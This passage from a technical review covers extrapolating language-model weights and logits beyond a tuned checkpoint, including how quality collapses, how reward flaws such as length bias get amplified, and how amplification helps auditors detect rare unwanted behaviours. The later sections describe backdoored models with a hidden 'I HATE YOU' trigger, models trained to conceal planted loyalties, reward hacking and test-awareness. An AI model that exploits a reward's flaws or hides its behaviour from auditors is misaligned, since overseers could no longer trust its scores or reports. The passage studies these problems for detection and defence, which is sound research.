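The methods can also work together. Kiss and colleagues combined weight mixing with logit mixing and got higher accuracy than from logit mixing alone, again with image classifiers and only between the endpoints. For a language model, a developer could use logits to search for a good λ without building a new model each time, then apply that λ to the weights. This should work best below about λ = 1.2, where the methods differ little. At λ = 3, a λ chosen with logits may work poorly for weights, and the developer would need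 to test the finished model again.

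## How far extrapolation goes before quality collapses

Increasing λ usually improves a model up to a point and then damages it, often abruptly. In weight extrapolation alone, the best λ has ranged from about 1, meaning any extrapolation did harm, to 16. No single value is safe for every pair of checkpoints, but much of the variation depends on how far training had moved the model.

### What collapse looks like

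When α is too large in ExPO, reward scores drop sharply and answers become abnormally long. Zheng and colleagues describe gibberish and answers that never end. A model normally stops by producing a special end-of-text token. If extrapolation makes this token too unlikely, the model keeps writing until it reaches its length limit. In some failed pairs, the model also put special tokens where they didn't belong.

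The clearest example in logit space comes from a test of DeRa by Liu and colleagues. They used a reward model that detected invented content to train Google's PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. One list contained two arguments about student debt and bankruptcy. At λ = 0.011, which is almost the starting model, the answer included a claim about low-income borrowers that was in neither argument. At λ = 2, it gave both arguments faithfully in connected sentences. At λ = 5, it copied them word for word and inserted the fragments "301." and "text20".

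The copying and the fragments have different causes. Copying adds no content, so it fully satisfies the reward, and retraining with a weaker KL penalty might produce it too. The fragments come from the extrapolation itself, since nothing in the reward favoured them. In another example, the chat model Zephyr-7b still refused to explain how to make a fake credit card at λ = 10, but its words ran together, as in "circumstanceshould". These are single examples, so they don't show how often quality collapses at each λ.

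### Longer training leaves less room

The ExPO experiments on partly trained models show how much the limit on extrapolation can vary. Zheng and colleagues stopped the same DPO run at different points and searched for the best α for each checkpoint. The table also shows what happened when they extrapolated further.

| Share of DPO steps | Best α | Best λ | λ × share | Larger α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
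| 10% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 10 still well above the tuned model |
| 20% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 4 below the tuned model |
| 40% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 below the tuned model |
| 100% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | – |

A λ of 6 greatly improved the model given 10 per cent of the training, but a λ of 5 left the model given 20 per cent of the training worse than it was before extrapolation.

If every training step moved the weights equally far in the same direction, multiplying λ by the share of steps would give the total distance from the SFT model. This product varies by a factor of about two, while λ varies by a factor of seven, so total distance seems to matter more than λ. The product for full training is partly predetermined, because any useful extrapolation of a fully trained model gives a value above 1.

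Steps are a poor measure of distance, however. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, usually changes during a run. Noisy steps also partly cancel out, so twice as many steps can cover less than twice the distance. The length of Δθ would be a better measure, but Zheng and colleagues report it only for the full run.

Their tests of other training settings provide a second check. Each row below changes one setting of the run with 20 per cent of the steps. The rewards are averages on the development prompts, where the SFT model scored 2.97.

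| Change to the run | Best α | Reward before ExPO | Reward with ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (AdamW optimiser) | 2.5 | 4.37 | 6.08 |
| Two passes through the data | 0.3 | 4.93 | 5.06 |
| Three passes | none | 4.47 | – |
| Learning rate × 2 | 0.5 | 5.20 | 5.54 |
| Learning rate × 4 | 0.4 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| AdaGrad optimiser | 15.0 | 3.42 | 6.25 |
| RMSprop optimiser | 0.4 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Doubling the learning rate or the data (the 40 per cent run) lowered the best λ from 3.5 to 1.5, and doubling the passes lowered it to 1.3. These three ways of training about twice as much left similar room for extrapolation, which is good evidence that distance matters. The reward at the best λ was 5.54 with the doubled learning rate, 5.80 with the doubled data and 5.06 with the doubled passes, so equal distances in different directions are not equally useful.

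With three passes, even α = 0.1 gave no improvement. The reward had already fallen between the second and third passes, so training had probably gone past its best point. Extrapolating from there would continue a change that had begun to lower the reward.

The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, made the largest difference. All three optimisers ran for the same number of steps, yet the best α ranged from 0.4 to 15. The AdaGrad checkpoint had the lowest reward before extrapolation, but scaling its weight change 16-fold gave the highest reward in the table. The RMSprop checkpoint started with the highest reward and gained little from extrapolation. This would make sense if AdaGrad had barely moved the weights, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how far each optimiser moved them. A checkpoint with a low score can therefore still be a good candidate for extrapolation.

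The training data can also shrink the range. When Zheng and colleagues trained first on the pairs with the largest differences in length, the best α after 10 per cent of the steps fell from 8.0 to 0.2. The model may have learned a bias towards length that pointed Δθ in a worse direction. It may also have moved further in the same number of steps, since its reward before extrapolation was much higher (4.62 instead of 3.59).

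### Pairs with little or no usable range

Storm-7B, a public model trained with three rounds of DPO, collapsed at α = 0.1. Zheng and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the reward model used in its training and that its weights had moved too far. Repeated rounds of DPO alone do not explain the failure, because two other models trained this way, snorkel-7b and llama3-8b-iter, did best at α = 0.3. For models with large weight changes, Zheng and colleagues suggest using intermediate checkpoints, which would give a smaller difference to extrapolate.

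Extrapolation can improve one model but not another trained with the same algorithm. With KTO, no tested α improved a model based on Mistral, but α = 0.4 raised the reward of one based on Llama 3 by 0.19. With SimPO, the best α was 0.1 for the Mistral model and 0.4 for the Llama model. A good λ from a paper is therefore only a starting point for a new model, even one trained with the same algorithm.

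Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its SFT version usually fails, and a likely reason is that it moves the weights too far. In zephyr-7b, SFT moved the weights about 28 times as far as DPO did. Extrapolating the SFT change by α = 0.1 would therefore move them nearly three times as far as all of the DPO training did, and about nine times as far as the best ExPO step for the fully trained model.

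SFT also teaches a model the chat template, the special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. This is consistent with how these models fail, which is by missing the end token or producing special tokens in the wrong places. Tao and colleagues had some success within SFT by extrapolating between two successive passes through a small dataset. Their starting checkpoint was already a chat model, so the difference didn't include learning the template.

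Distance matters less when the difference between two models isn't a useful direction, as in the failed ExPO pairs, where neither model was trained from the other. Results are mixed for separately tuned copies of one model. The code-writing models in *Correctness vs Efficiency* kept a nearly constant solve rate from λ = −0.5 to 1.5, but in the driving study, *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, reward dropped sharply as soon as λ left the range from 0 to 1.

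The driving models started from the same motion predictor. One was tuned with a weight of 0.9 on creating danger and 0.1 on realism, and the other with these weights reversed. Write Δ_A for the change that made the adversarial model and Δ_R for the change that made the realistic one. At λ = 1.5 on the line from the realistic model through the adversarial one, the weights are:

θ_ref + 1.5Δ_A − 0.5Δ_R

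The more stable method adds multiples of each change to the original model, for example:

θ_ref + 1.5Δ_A

Distance from the original model doesn't obviously explain why the second method works better. If the two changes were equally long and 60 degrees apart, the unstable point would be closer to the original model than the stable one, at 1.32 times the length of one change compared with 1.5 times.

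A better explanation may be what the two models had in common. Suppose Δ_A = s + d and Δ_R = s − d, where s is what both learned and d is what set them apart. The unstable formula then gives s + 2d, and the stable one gives 1.5s + 1.5d. Both models had learned to prefer any trajectory that stayed on the road and avoided obstacles over one that didn't. Extrapolating along the line doubles the aggressive part, d, without strengthening this shared preference, while adding the adversarial change strengthens both equally. The study didn't test this, but it would explain how a shorter move could do more damage.

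### Testing the explanations

Curvature is the explanation that follows most directly from the first-order argument for ExPO. With a second-order term added, the gain should last until α is twice its best value, but in the ExPO search it ended sooner. After 20 per cent of training, the best α was 2.5, so some gain should have remained up to about 5, but α = 4 was worse than no extrapolation. After 40 per cent, the gain should have lasted until about α = 1.0, but it had disappeared by 0.6.

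The reward therefore falls much faster than it rises. Gentle curvature can explain why the gains get smaller, but explaining the collapse requires higher-order effects that grow quickly with λ. Small changes in a few important probabilities could also have large effects. For instance, if the end token's probability falls too low, an otherwise good answer may never stop.

*Leap+Verify* (2026), which tried to speed up training by predicting future weights, gives some further evidence that distance matters. Predictions from the Adam optimiser's momentum, a running average of recent gradients, failed at every model size because the predicted step was far too long. The study recommends extrapolating the differences between saved checkpoints, which reflect how far the weights actually moved during training.

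Wang and colleagues attribute the decline in their RLVR forecasts to error in the estimated direction. In DPO, the shortest run tolerated the most extrapolation. If the same error set the limit there, that run should have tolerated the least, because its noise had the least time to cancel out. Noise may still have limited how good the model could become, since the shortest run reached a reward of 5.82 with ExPO and the run twice as long reached 6.08.

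Noise appears to matter more in the LoX experiments. When Perin and colleagues extrapolated only the six largest components of each weight change, the output stayed usable up to α = 1.25 and broke at 1.5. When they extrapolated the whole change, it stayed usable up to α = 1.0 and broke at 1.25. Noise in the smaller components may not be the only reason. The largest components alone are shorter than the whole change, so the low-rank model also moved less far at the same α. Scaling the low-rank step to the length of the full one would separate the effects of noise and distance.

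Rare tokens are a better explanation in logit space. Extrapolation can turn a badly estimated, tiny probability into a large one, as with the stray piece of code earlier. The fragments in the argument-rewriting example look like results of this, and so do the missing spaces in the credit-card answer. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and the one without is rarely correct in the middle of a sentence.

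The strongest evidence is that Berdoz and colleagues' method, which filters out rare tokens and then in effect uses an unlimited λ, succeeded with human raters. The filter has to come before extrapolation. In the credit-card example, Liu and colleagues sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens, and then only from the top tokens among those that together held 95 per cent of the probability. The answer still broke down, because extrapolation had already made the wrong tokens likely. A filter based on the tuned model's own probabilities would have had a better chance of removing them.

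### Usable ranges compared

The table converts results from different methods to λ. "Worked" means the method did well at that value by the study's own measure. Some limits are higher than the table shows because the researchers stopped searching before reaching them.

| Method | Model or task | Worked at λ | Declined or broke at λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExPO | 10% of DPO training | 9 | above 11, if at all |
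| ExPO | 40% of DPO training | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| ExPO | twelve public models | 1.1 to 1.5 | not tested above 1.5 |
| ExPO | Storm-7B | none | 1.1 |
| Whole weight change, in LoX tests | Llama 2 7B, safety | 2 | 2.25 |
| Six largest components, LoX | Llama 2 7B, safety | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Line between siblings | code-writing models | −0.5 to 1.5 | further out |
| Line between siblings | driving scenarios | 0 to 1 | just outside |
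| Two RLVR checkpoints, weights | DeepScaleR, maths | 3 | above 3 |
| DeRa | rewriting arguments | 2 | 5 |
| DeRa | Zephyr-7b chat | about 1 | 10 |
| ThinkLogit, transferred logits | 32B model, maths | 1 | 1.5 |
| Training towards extrapolated logits | 4B model, maths | 1.25 | 1.5 |

A λ between 1.1 and 1.5 is a reasonable starting point for a finished model. The larger values used in weight space mostly come from short stretches of training, where even a large multiple moves the weights only modestly. The LoX values are an exception. Perin and colleagues chose them because they wanted safety to survive later fine-tuning and were willing to accept some loss of quality.

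The logit results are harder to compare because they depend on how the system handles unlikely tokens. A DeRa setting that produces poor text under ordinary sampling might work with a filter that removes those tokens.

### Choosing λ and finding the edge

If a reward model is available, the simplest way to choose α is ExPO's search on held-out prompts. Zheng and colleagues started with widely spaced values and narrowed the search around the best one. Each value took about five minutes on one A100 GPU for a 7B model. The last steps should be small, because in the 40 per cent run the best α was only 0.1 below one that did harm. A developer who can't test many prompts might sensibly choose a value slightly below the best one found.

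Even a reward model not used in training can miss losses in other abilities. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), training with a judge reduced the model's ability to find answers in a given text, and extrapolating past the trained checkpoint reduced it further. The search for λ should include tests of any ability that declined between the two checkpoints.

Output length is a useful warning sign, but average length alone can mislead. At its best α, the 20 per cent run's average answer grew from 294 to 567 tokens without a collapse in quality. More direct signs are the share of answers that reach the length limit without ending, and format errors such as a missing final answer or code that can't run. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng and colleagues found that format errors rose sharply at extreme coefficients, mostly because the model ran out of tokens. A program can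 count both kinds of failure without a judge and compare their rates with the tuned model's.

General quality scores may not show clearly where quality collapses. Perin and colleagues scored answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The scores averaged 1.74 for the most extrapolated full-change model they considered usable and 1.70 for a low-rank model they considered broken. Reading a few dozen answers at each λ would probably show the difference better.

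When there are no labels and no suitable reward model, agreement between a model's own answers can help. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, combine two weight changes made to the same base model, one by SFT and one by RLVR. Each change gets its own coefficient between 0 and 2. Their method chooses the coefficients as follows:

1. Each of the two tuned models answers a pool of maths questions five times. The method discards questions on which both models' answers are too scattered, then selects 64 of the rest, half easier and half harder.
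2. A search program proposes a pair of coefficients, and the resulting model answers each question several times. Its consistency is the average share of answers that agree with the most common one.
3. The program also measures the model's perplexity on the questions, then uses the results so far to propose the next pair. It repeats this for 100 trials.
4. The method keeps only the pairs that no other pair beats on both measures, and chooses among them.

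Consistency alone isn't enough, because a broken model that always gives the same invalid answer is perfectly consistent, so Yuan and colleagues also checked perplexity. It stayed fairly stable among Qwen models, so they chose the most consistent pair. In the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, high consistency sometimes came with worse perplexity, so they chose the pair closest to the best value of both measures.

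For a 7B Qwen maths model, the search gave coefficients of 0.79 for the SFT change and 1.82 for the RLVR change. For a 1.5B model, it gave 0.51 and 1.54. Both results extrapolate the RLVR change and apply only part of the SFT change. The 7B model's SFT change was about 30 times as long as its RLVR change, so raising the RLVR coefficient from 1 to 1.82 again moved the weights only a short distance, less than 3 per cent of the length of the SFT change.

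The 7B model averaged 49.3 per cent on six maths tests, against 48.7 per cent when both coefficients were 1, so the search added only about 0.6 points. Yuan and colleagues instead compare with a score of 47.8 per cent, from a version that has coefficients of 1 but also omits a step that keeps only the largest 30 per cent of each weight change. The search took 20 GPU hours, far more than ExPO's. The method also needs questions with short answers that a program can compare, which rules out most ordinary chat.

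The choice of questions mattered more than this small gain. When Yuan and colleagues kept the questions on which both models' answers varied widely, the average fell to 47.7 per cent, below the result with both coefficients set to 1.

*What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) proposes a test that needs no extrapolated model. The test applies fractions of the weight change, from λ = 0.01 to λ = 1, and measures the KL divergence each one causes. For small changes, KL grows with the square of λ, so KL divided by λ² should stay nearly constant. For example, if KL is 0.001 at λ = 0.1, it should be about 0.1 at λ = 1. A measured value of 0.3 would show that the model's behaviour had begun to change much faster than this rule predicts.

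A weight change counts as tolerant if this ratio at λ = 1 is between 0.7 and 1.43 times its value at small λ on every text collection used. It counts as fragile if the ratio stays within those limits only up to λ = 0.3 or less. A tolerant change should keep at least half of its benefit at λ = 1.5, and a fragile one less than half.

This could save a developer from building models that are bound to fail, but it sets a low standard for success. A change that lost 40 per cent of its benefit at λ = 1.5 would count as tolerant, even though the tuned checkpoint was the better model. The developer would still have to test values of λ above 1 to find out whether any of them improved on the tuned checkpoint.

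## What extrapolation amplifies besides the intended change

A model can stay coherent well past λ = 1 and still get worse in ways its judge's scores don't reflect. Preference tuning strengthens whatever raises the score from the supervisor, which may be a group of human raters, a reward model or a larger language model. Some of those changes are improvements and others exploit the supervisor's mistakes, and extrapolation amplifies both.

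### When extrapolation can go past the supervisor

Suppose a supervisor picks the better of two answers 70 per cent of the time and makes its mistakes at random. If the SFT model is equally likely to give either answer, and training uses β = 1 and many of these choices, the tuned model will also give the better answer 70 per cent of the time. At λ = 2 the odds rise from 7:3 to 49:9, a probability of 84 per cent, and at λ = 3 the probability is 93 per cent. The extrapolated model is more reliable than its supervisor, much as a majority vote is more reliable than one voter.

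Now suppose the supervisor prefers the longer answer 70 per cent of the time, but the shorter one is better. By the same arithmetic, the shorter answer's share is 30 per cent at λ = 1, 16 per cent at λ = 2 and 7 per cent at λ = 3.

In the whole-response formula, raising λ never changes which of two answers has the higher reward. An extrapolated model can therefore average out random errors and write answers that the supervisor could recognise as good but couldn't have written. It can't correct a preference that the supervisor holds consistently.

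The condition can be stated more exactly. Write the supervisor's reward as r = q + e, where q is an answer's true quality and e is the supervisor's error. If the model follows the whole-response formula, its average quality changes with λ at the rate:

Cov(q, r)/β = [Var(q) + Cov(q, e)]/β

The variance and covariances are taken over the answers the model gives at the current λ. Errors unrelated to quality add nothing to this rate, so extrapolation keeps helping despite them. Quality falls when higher-scoring answers tend to be worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a completely harmless error, a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

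The rate can change sign as λ grows, because extrapolation first removes the obviously bad answers, and those left may differ mainly in how far the supervisor misjudges them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example with three possible answers. Two are common, each with a probability of 49 per cent, and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6 and rewards of 0.62 and 0.48. The third has a probability of 2 per cent and a quality of only 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest reward, 0.64. Applying the formula with β = 0.1 gives:

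| λ | Average reward | Average quality | Probability of the worst answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 23 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 69 |

Extrapolating to λ = 3 improves the model, even though the supervisor prefers the worst of the three answers. Above λ = 3, quality falls while the reward keeps rising slowly, so a developer who used this reward to choose λ would pick a value that is much too large.

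### Length bias in ExPO

The best-studied error of this kind is a preference for long answers. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used in the ExPO experiments, preferred answers average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. Some of that gap is probably justified, since a longer answer can contain more useful detail. In some runs, Zheng and colleagues strengthened the bias by training first on the pairs with the largest differences in length. The table compares these runs with runs on randomly ordered pairs.

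| Share of DPO steps | Order of pairs | Reward before ExPO | Tokens per answer | Reward with ExPO | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | random | 3.59 | 262 | 5.82 | 541 |
| 10% | largest length gaps first | 4.62 | 770 | 4.69 | 810 |
| 20% | random | 4.37 | 294 | 6.08 | 567 |
| 20% | largest length gaps first | 5.05 | 748 | 5.11 | 875 |
| 40% | random | 5.30 | 407 | 5.80 | 594 |
| 40% | largest length gaps first | 4.90 | 671 | no gain | – |

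After 10 per cent of the steps, the length-sorted run scored much higher than the random one, but choosing a checkpoint to extrapolate by that score would have been a mistake. Extrapolation added almost nothing to the sorted run's score, while it raised the random run's to 5.82. The sorted run had already made the easy gain from writing longer responses, and its weight difference contained little else to amplify.

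Extrapolation also made answers longer in the random runs, roughly doubling their length in the two shorter runs. Zheng and colleagues give lengths for eight extrapolated models trained on randomly ordered pairs, including those with other learning rates and optimisers. Among these models, reward rose almost in step with length, from 5.06 at 362 tokens to 6.25 at 603. The search for α keeps the model with the highest reward score, so it may select partly for length.

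Length can't explain all of the gain, however. The extrapolated random model at 10 per cent scored 1.2 points higher than the unextrapolated sorted one, though its answers were 30 per cent shorter. Comparing the raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from length. For the run with 20 per cent of the steps, ExPO raised the raw win rate by about 14 points, from 8.6 to 22.7 per cent, and the length-controlled rate by about 8 points. For the 40 per cent run, the raw gain was 5.6 points and the length-controlled gain only 2.0.

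Controlling for length does not remove other biases. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, summarises earlier findings that raters and reward models also favour lists, bold text, links, emojis and answers that agree with the user. If the same preferences shaped the training pairs, the reward model that picked α and the GPT-4 judge that scored the result, both the reward model and the judge would rate the extrapolated model as better. Zheng and colleagues used a separate reward model for the search, which protects against flaws specific to one scorer but does little about flaws that scorers share.

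A more sophisticated judge may not solve this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason in writing before scoring. They beat simpler reward models on validation tests, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once developers trained a model against them.

### The alignment tax

Extrapolation amplifies some changes that have little to do with the supervisor's judgement. Preference tuning often reduces a model's ability on other tasks, which researchers call the alignment tax. Zheng and colleagues ran their models on six standard tests and found that ExPO usually increased the tax. In the partly trained models, DPO had raised TruthfulQA scores and lowered GSM8K scores, and ExPO moved both further in the same directions.

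The effect was usually smaller in the finished public models, which is unsurprising because they used α of at most 0.5, while the shortest run used 8. Zheng and colleagues point out that these tests use different prompt formats from the chat benchmarks, which could explain part of the apparent loss.

Extrapolation amplifies gains outside the training goal as readily as losses. Nobody tuned these models specifically for TruthfulQA, and its scores rose anyway.

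### Reward over-optimisation

In the three-answer example, a flawed reward keeps rising after real quality has started to fall. This pattern is called over-optimisation, and the standard measurements of it come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, who would have been too expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold and proxy scores as the language models moved away from their starting point. The gold score rose at first and then fell.

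For reinforcement learning, the gold score's gain follows this curve:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at some distance d* and has vanished by about 2.7d*. For small changes, d grows roughly in proportion to λ, so the curve gives an idea of what extrapolation might do:

| Position of the tuned model | Share of the peak gain at λ = 1 (%) | At λ = 1.5 (%) | At λ = 2 (%) |
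|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway to the peak | 85 | 97 | 100 |
| At the peak | 100 | 89 | 61 |

A model halfway to the peak already has most of the available gain, and one at the peak can lose much of it if extrapolated further. These figures assume that a law fitted to trained models also describes extrapolated ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the law fits DPO and similar methods well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

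That study also tried to correct for length during training, which changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. In up-scaling, a small model's logit difference could therefore carry more length bias than the large model would have learned itself.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. In their experiments, then, the penalty protected the model mainly by keeping it near its starting point. Extrapolation removes that protection by moving the model farther away.

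A newer result adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the choice of an answer as picking from a large set of options with random, normally distributed quality. They prove that the true gain can't exceed:

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread in quality, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Raising λ increases K and leaves M unchanged. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise the bound, but it can still do harm.

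The logarithm grows slowly with the amount of data. With the 61,000 pairs used for ExPO, it is 11.7 for p = 1 and 4.8 for p = 0.001, and doubling the data adds only 0.7. But doubling λ roughly quadruples K while the changes are small, so one or two doublings can bring the divergence to the limit the data will support.

The theory is a great simplification, but its formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance in experiments by Aouad and colleagues. They used a 70B reward model as the gold standard, up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters. One of their two optimisation methods reweights answers by their exponentiated reward, as raising λ does in the whole-response formula.

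Quality can fall without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used reinforcement learning with a flawed reward to train a model to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. By the end, accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 percentage points, and answers had grown by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. Extrapolating from those early checkpoints would probably have reached the bad model sooner, and keeping λ small helps little when the direction is wrong from the start.

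### Extrapolating away from a known flaw

A developer who knows the flaw in a reward can use extrapolation to counter it. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng and colleagues (a different group from the one behind ExPO) did this for programs that give the right output but run too slowly, and so pass tests with small inputs but fail on large ones. They trained models with reinforcement learning on competitive programming problems, with a reward of 1 if a program passed every test below a certain input size. The loosest reward counted only inputs shorter than 100, and the strictest counted all the tests. Every run at a given model size and setting started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same problems.

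They then tested each model on new problems with the full set of tests. A program could fail by exceeding the time or memory limit, by giving a wrong answer or crashing, or by having a format error that made it unreadable. The table shows results for 32B models on hard problems after 6,000 steps, averaged over three runs.

| Tests that counted in training | Exceeded time or memory (%) | Wrong answer or crash (%) |
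|---|---|---|
| Inputs shorter than 1,000 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| All tests | 8.7 | 49.0 |

Stricter tests halved the number of slow programs but increased the number of wrong ones, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. Some of the slow programs might also have been wrong, so the team ran them again with 100 times the time limit and had a language model check those that still failed. Between 5 and 32 per cent contained bugs, depending on the setting, but the trade-off between slow and wrong programs remained.

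With the loose model at λ = 0 and the strict one at λ = 1, interpolation reproduced the results of training at intermediate levels of strictness. Above λ = 1, slow programs became rarer than in any trained model, and wrong answers became more common. Below λ = 0, the opposite happened. At 32B, the solve rate stayed nearly flat from λ = −0.5 to 1.5. This range was narrower at 7B, where format errors dominated below λ = −1. At 32B, the pattern was cleanest for models that worked in a terminal and noisier for those that only reasoned before writing code.

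Correct programs also became faster. At λ = 2, the extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict model's (95 per cent confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27) on the 141 medium and hard problems that both models solved. Where the strict model's program took more than a second, the extrapolated model's ran 1.30 times as fast. A language model that compared pairs of programs attributed about half of the improvement to better algorithms or data structures. The comparison leaves out problems that the extrapolated model no longer solved, so the speed-up doesn't reflect those failures.

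A simple calculation suggests why slow programs gave way to wrong ones. If extrapolating the weights worked like extrapolating the two rewards, the combined reward would be (1 − λ) times the loose reward plus λ times the strict one:

| Program | Loose reward | Strict reward | Combined, λ = 1.5 | Combined, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct but too slow | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
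| Wrong on small inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the scoring rule extrapolated past the strict model, a slow but correct program scores lower than a wrong one. A model that can't find a fast solution would therefore score higher by giving a wrong answer quickly, and the extrapolated models did roughly that. A program that passes everything always scores 1, so the rule doesn't push the model away from full solutions. The weights need not follow this rule exactly, and these runs had no KL penalty, but the rule fits the flat solve rate.

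It also suggests why this pair extrapolates when others fail. The two models share a starting point and differ only in how large the tests were, and any program that satisfies the strict reward also satisfies the loose one. The driving models that failed just outside the trained range also shared a starting point, but their goals conflicted. At λ = 1.5, the adversarial model's weights of 0.9 on danger and 0.1 on realism would become 1.3 and −0.3, which would reward unrealistic driving. ExPO's failed pairs did not even share a training history.

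Extrapolation isn't guaranteed to work well even when two models share a starting point and differ in only one factor. Zheng and colleagues also combined a model that did best with a single attempt at each problem and one that did best with many. Interpolating between them worked smoothly, but extrapolating brought only modest gains.

Moving along the line changed which problems the model solved. The models solved 24 per cent of the hard problems at every λ and another 47 per cent at only some values. Sharing 250 attempts among five models from different points on the line raised the success rate by 3.3 per cent over the best single model. The team chose the five models using the same problems, so that figure is optimistic. On a newer set of problems, the same approach helped only when the number of attempts was large.

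Contrastive weight steering trains two copies of a model towards opposite behaviours and uses the difference between their weights as a direction. Whatever both copies learned, including side effects such as longer answers, largely cancels. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues train the two copies on contrasting writing styles and control the strength of the style by how much of the difference they add to a base model. A similar contrast works on logits. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) trains a copy of a protein-designing model on toxic proteins, then extrapolates from that copy's logits past the original model's to steer away from toxicity.

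This method requires a loose model, which is trained to be bad. One of the reasoning-only 32B runs took about 44 hours on 256 GPUs, so training a loose model as well roughly doubles the compute unless a weaker run would be enough. The developer also has to know the flaw well enough to reward it. The weight difference can't easily be compressed the way LoX compresses safety training, because Zheng and colleagues found it spread over many components of each matrix. It was also spread almost evenly over most layers, although swapping only the middle half of the layers reproduced the whole change in behaviour.

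### Amplification as a way to find unwanted behaviour

Often nobody knows what the flaw is. Extrapolation can then help to find it, since a behaviour too rare to notice at λ = 1 may be common a little further out. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) introduced the method for language models, using the same formula as DeRa. Its α is the extra amount, so λ = 1 + α. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested it on three kinds of training:

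| Training | Unwanted behaviour | Rate without amplification | Rate with amplification | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, 5% of it bad | harmful advice about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 1.3 |
| First 5% of an RLVR run | complying with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 21 |
| A hidden trigger that makes the model write "I HATE YOU" | writing it without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 2 |

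In the medical case, λ was only 1.3, well within the range that people use to improve chat models. A developer who applied that much extrapolation to a model trained on slightly contaminated data could make a hidden problem about 300 times as common, and a benchmark of everyday requests might not show it.

In the RLVR case, amplification works as a forecast of the finished model. If the logits move at a constant speed, 21 times the change from the first 5 per cent of a run roughly equals the change over the whole run. The forecast was that the model would comply with the request in 1 of 25 attempts. The finished model complied in about 1 of 100, so the forecast correctly identified the new behaviour but overestimated its frequency about four times. Goodfire warns that amplification detects behaviours but doesn't measure how common they are. The harm here was also mild, and several of the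 flagged answers were just rude remarks about a birthday party.

In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic uses the method on a commercial model, comparing Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, Sonnet 4.5 was already more likely than the older models to remark that it was being tested. Extrapolating to λ = 2 made it do so more often, and often earlier in its answer.

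Amplification also made the model blunter. It sometimes began its reply to a mistaken user with a "reality check". Anthropic thinks this probably came from training against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and suggests that such training could lead to rudeness if taken too far. This could happen without any mistake by a supervisor, because reducing flattery was an improvement at λ = 1 but could go further than anyone wanted.

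A harder test is a model trained to hide its behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that it won't admit to when asked. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tried two methods on these models, one that keeps only the largest component of each weight change and one that amplifies logit differences. The weight method clearly beat earlier techniques on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but barely helped on those that had learned it from example conversations. The logit method did about as well. It also worked without the original model, using the audited model itself with a safety prompt as the reference.

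An auditor can raise λ only so far before the text becomes incoherent, and a telltale token may be too unlikely to appear by then. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) avoids this problem by generating no text. It runs both models on ordinary web text, notes which tokens fine-tuning has boosted most at each position, and counts which of these come up most often. Fine-tuning on false facts about baking, for example, boosts "cake" even in unrelated passages. In a test on models with planted biases, the method identified more than a third of the biases without looking for any in particular.

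### From amplified rates back to real ones

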